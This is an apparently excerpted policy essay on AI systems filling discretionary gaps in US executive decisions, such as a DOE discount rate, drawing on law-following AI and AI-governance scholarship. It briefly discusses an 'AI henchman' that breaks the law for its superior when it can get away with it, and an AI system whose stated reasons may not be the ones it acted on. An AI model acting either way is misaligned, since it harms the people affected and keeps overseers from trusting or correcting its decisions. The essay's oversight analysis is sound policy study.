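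A fixed procedure is still the best option for many small questions. It treats similar cases alike, takes little time, and lets people see when officials change it. Its main risk is that one bad assumption will affect every decision. An official therefore needs to choose the procedure openly and revisit it, rather than let the system invent one.

### Relying on trained dispositions

If nobody provides an instruction or a procedure, the system will usually still produce a rate. The number might come from economics textbooks in its training data, or from later training in which the developer rewarded cautious answers. This is likely to happen by default because it takes no official's time.

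It also gives influence to companies that nobody elected. Schneier and Sanders point out that a few corporations decide what data the most widely used models learn from and which instructions they follow. These companies can change a model's biases without the public noticing. Political leaders can also pressure the companies, which have an interest in pleasing them. A President might therefore influence thousands of decisions through a supplier without issuing an order that Congress or a court could examine.

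Developers don't fully control these dispositions either. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from 2024. Google had tuned its Gemini image generator to show a wider range of people, and the generator produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google explained that it had failed to account for requests where a range made no sense. A disposition that a company adds for ordinary customers could also have unexpected effects on a pollution limit or a benefits claim.

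Human officials also bring habits from their education and earlier jobs, but they come from many different schools and professions, and no single institution can retrain them all at once. A company could test its model on policy questions and publish the results, which is more than agencies do with new recruits. Still, an agency couldn't tell a court that it chose 7 percent because its software tends to choose that figure. If the agency relied on a justification that the system wrote afterwards, nobody would know whether the stated reasons had affected the choice.

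### Obedient machines and independent-minded officials

Many people would welcome a more obedient executive branch. Rozenshtein recalls President Truman's prediction of what would follow when Eisenhower, used to the army, gave orders from the Oval Office: "nothing will happen". Unelected officials can delay, misread or quietly ignore a policy they dislike. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the President and Vice President are elected by the whole country. On that premise, an executor that promptly carries out the President's decisions looks more democratic. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could, in theory, let new leaders quickly do what their voters wanted.

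This argument is persuasive for decisions that elected leaders have made. If Congress or the President sets a discount rate, a civil servant who prefers a different rate has no good claim to use it. But where elected leaders have given no instruction, obedience can't make the decision theirs, and the answer will come from an official, a procedure or the model.

Schneier and Sanders also see value in the independence that frustrates Presidents. They compare the civil service to ballast because its size and continuity make sudden changes harder. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains in more detail how this check works. Employees have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and they may fear prosecution under a later President. Some refuse orders for moral reasons or tell the press about abuses, such as the torture of prisoners at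 Abu Ghraib. AI systems would have none of these motives unless somebody designed them to act as if they did. They could also act before a court had time to intervene.

The three scholars don't oppose government AI, and some of them want it to have an expansive role. Their article is a research agenda, so they mostly ask which safeguards would work. They ask whether a system could report to congressional committees in real time or comply automatically with court orders, and whether Congress should approve each system separately for particular tasks. Some of these measures would also help with lawful gaps. If a system reported every significant question it had answered without an instruction, Congress could see what it had left open and correct the answers it disliked.

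Spreading discretion among many officials protects people better against abuses than against bad technical choices. Thousands of civil servants were in place in February 2025, but they didn't stop the White House from changing the discount rates in its government-wide guidance. They have more influence over the many smaller choices that no guidance covers, though this makes decisions less consistent.

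### Refusing unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues want AI agents in government to obey their superiors only within the law. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that would break the law for its superior whenever it could get away with it. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that their proposal draws on the traditional law of agency, under which a person acting for someone else still has an independent duty to follow the law.

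They illustrate the danger with a prisoner who needs daily medicine to keep his sight. A vengeful warden forges a doctor's note to stop the treatment, and the prisoner's eyes are permanently damaged. He can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights. But if an AI system ran the prison and did the same, he couldn't sue it, because it isn't a "person" under the relevant statute. In a state with strong immunity from lawsuits, he might have no other remedy. A system that refused to withhold the medicine would be much safer.

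They also think the law is a more legitimate source of limits than the values of AI developers. Elected legislators make it, its official texts are public, and courts can resolve disputes about it. This is a strong case for refusing illegal orders. In the appliance example, a law-following system would refuse to weaken an existing standard, because Congress has forbidden that. But it would comply whether the Secretary ordered it to use 3 percent or 7 percent.

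O'Keefe and colleagues don't claim that legal compliance is enough, and they treat unclear law as an open problem. The system could predict how a court would rule. That would help with a disputed word, as long as the prediction didn't assume hidden evidence or bribed judges. But many legal questions inside the executive branch never reach a court. And if the system predicts that judges would uphold either discount rate, it still has to choose between two lawful rates.

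Relying on AI predictions of how courts would rule could also give some judges too much influence. If every government system adopted the latest ruling, a single trial judge could change how all of them behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of randomly chosen judges. They also ask whether Congress could lawfully require the executive branch's systems to reject a President's interpretation of the law. That question matters a great deal because the 2025 order makes such interpretations binding on employees.

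Existing law may be a poor guide to some lawful choices because lawmakers wrote it with only people in mind. According to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), actions that are harmless when people take them can become harmful when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale. For instance, monitoring every home's electricity use to catch inefficient appliances might greatly reduce people's privacy, even if each check was lawful on its own.

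### Delegating under conditions

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, borrows rules from administrative law for when people should hand decisions to AI. Caputo's conditions are a limited purpose, clear guidance, reasons for each decision, review, and public participation. People might keep the most serious decisions, such as how to use autonomous weapons, for themselves.

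Caputo's examples come from AI governance. An AI system could research and propose the level of risk at which a company must fully evaluate a new model, and an accountable person would accept or reject that threshold. The system could also divide staff time among safety tests, though a person would have to approve very large changes.

DOE could choose its discount rate in much the same way. The Secretary would state the aim, such as protecting households from purchases that don't pay off within a reasonable time. The system would compare rates against that aim, show which standards each rate would allow, publish a proposal, and answer the public's comments. The Secretary would then choose. This would take far less of the Secretary's time than researching the question personally, and it would leave a record that a court could review.

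But some of the borrowed safeguards are weaker than they look. Caputo compares the guidance for an AI system to an intelligible principle, and courts have accepted "the public interest" as one. An official who gave a system guidance that vague would leave most of the decision to the system. To keep control, officials would have to give the system much more specific guidance than the Constitution requires Congress to give them.

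An AI system's stated reasons are also useful only if they are the ones it acted on. Courts require the same of an agency's reasons. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to check an AI system's reasoning more thoroughly than anyone can check a person's. Until they can do so reliably, testing the system's behaviour would be safer. If its stated reason for choosing 7 percent is the burden on buyers, it should choose a lower rate when testers remove most of that burden from the example.

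### Could Congress leave fewer gaps?

AI might also reduce the number of questions that reach an executor. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (2025), expect legislators to use AI to write more detailed statutes, which would leave the executive branch less discretion. A small congressional office could draft provisions on many more subjects and check a long bill for inconsistencies. If an insurance bill repeated its list of covered disasters but left one out in a single place, the software could find the omission. It could also warn the drafters of an appliance law that they had listed seven factors without mentioning a discount rate, and show them how much the rate matters.

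Schneier and Sanders cite a study of laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, which found that major laws were 65 percent more complex when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. Complexity here means how precisely each law divided power among branches, agencies and officials. The result fits Epstein and O'Halloran's earlier finding about divided government. AI would make such detailed laws easier to write.

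The political scientists Binder and Maltzman, in Governing's *Trying to Strengthen Congress, the Supreme Court Has Weakened It*, doubt that more expertise would solve the problem. Legislators often have to accept vague wording to pass a law, because each added detail gives them something else to disagree about. In the imaginary Senate vote, a drafting tool that drew attention to the missing discount rate could have split the 55 supporters and defeated the bill.

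Vagueness can also keep a law useful. Binder and Maltzman note that the Environmental Protection Agency used 1990 clean-air legislation to limit methane three decades later, when climate change had become a much larger concern. A very detailed law might have made the agency wait for Congress to act again.

The end of *Chevron* was supposed to push Congress to write clearer laws. *Loper Bright's Penalty-Default Rule*, from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, welcomes that pressure but adds that Congress can be specific without regulating every technical detail. Congress could, for example, tell DOE to value savings as a typical household would and leave economists to estimate the number. But a year after the decision, an opinion article in The Hill criticized Congress for having taken no meaningful steps to review or update the affected laws.

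AI could still help if legislators are willing to bargain. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether it could help Congress quickly negotiate laws with support from both parties. A system might propose 5 percent as a compromise, or suggest tying the rate to a published interest rate so that neither side had to accept the other's number. If that failed, the two sides might agree on who should decide. They could require the Secretary to choose the rate personally, after public comment, and to publish the reasons. An AI executor would then know whom to ask, although the law itself would still not set the rate.
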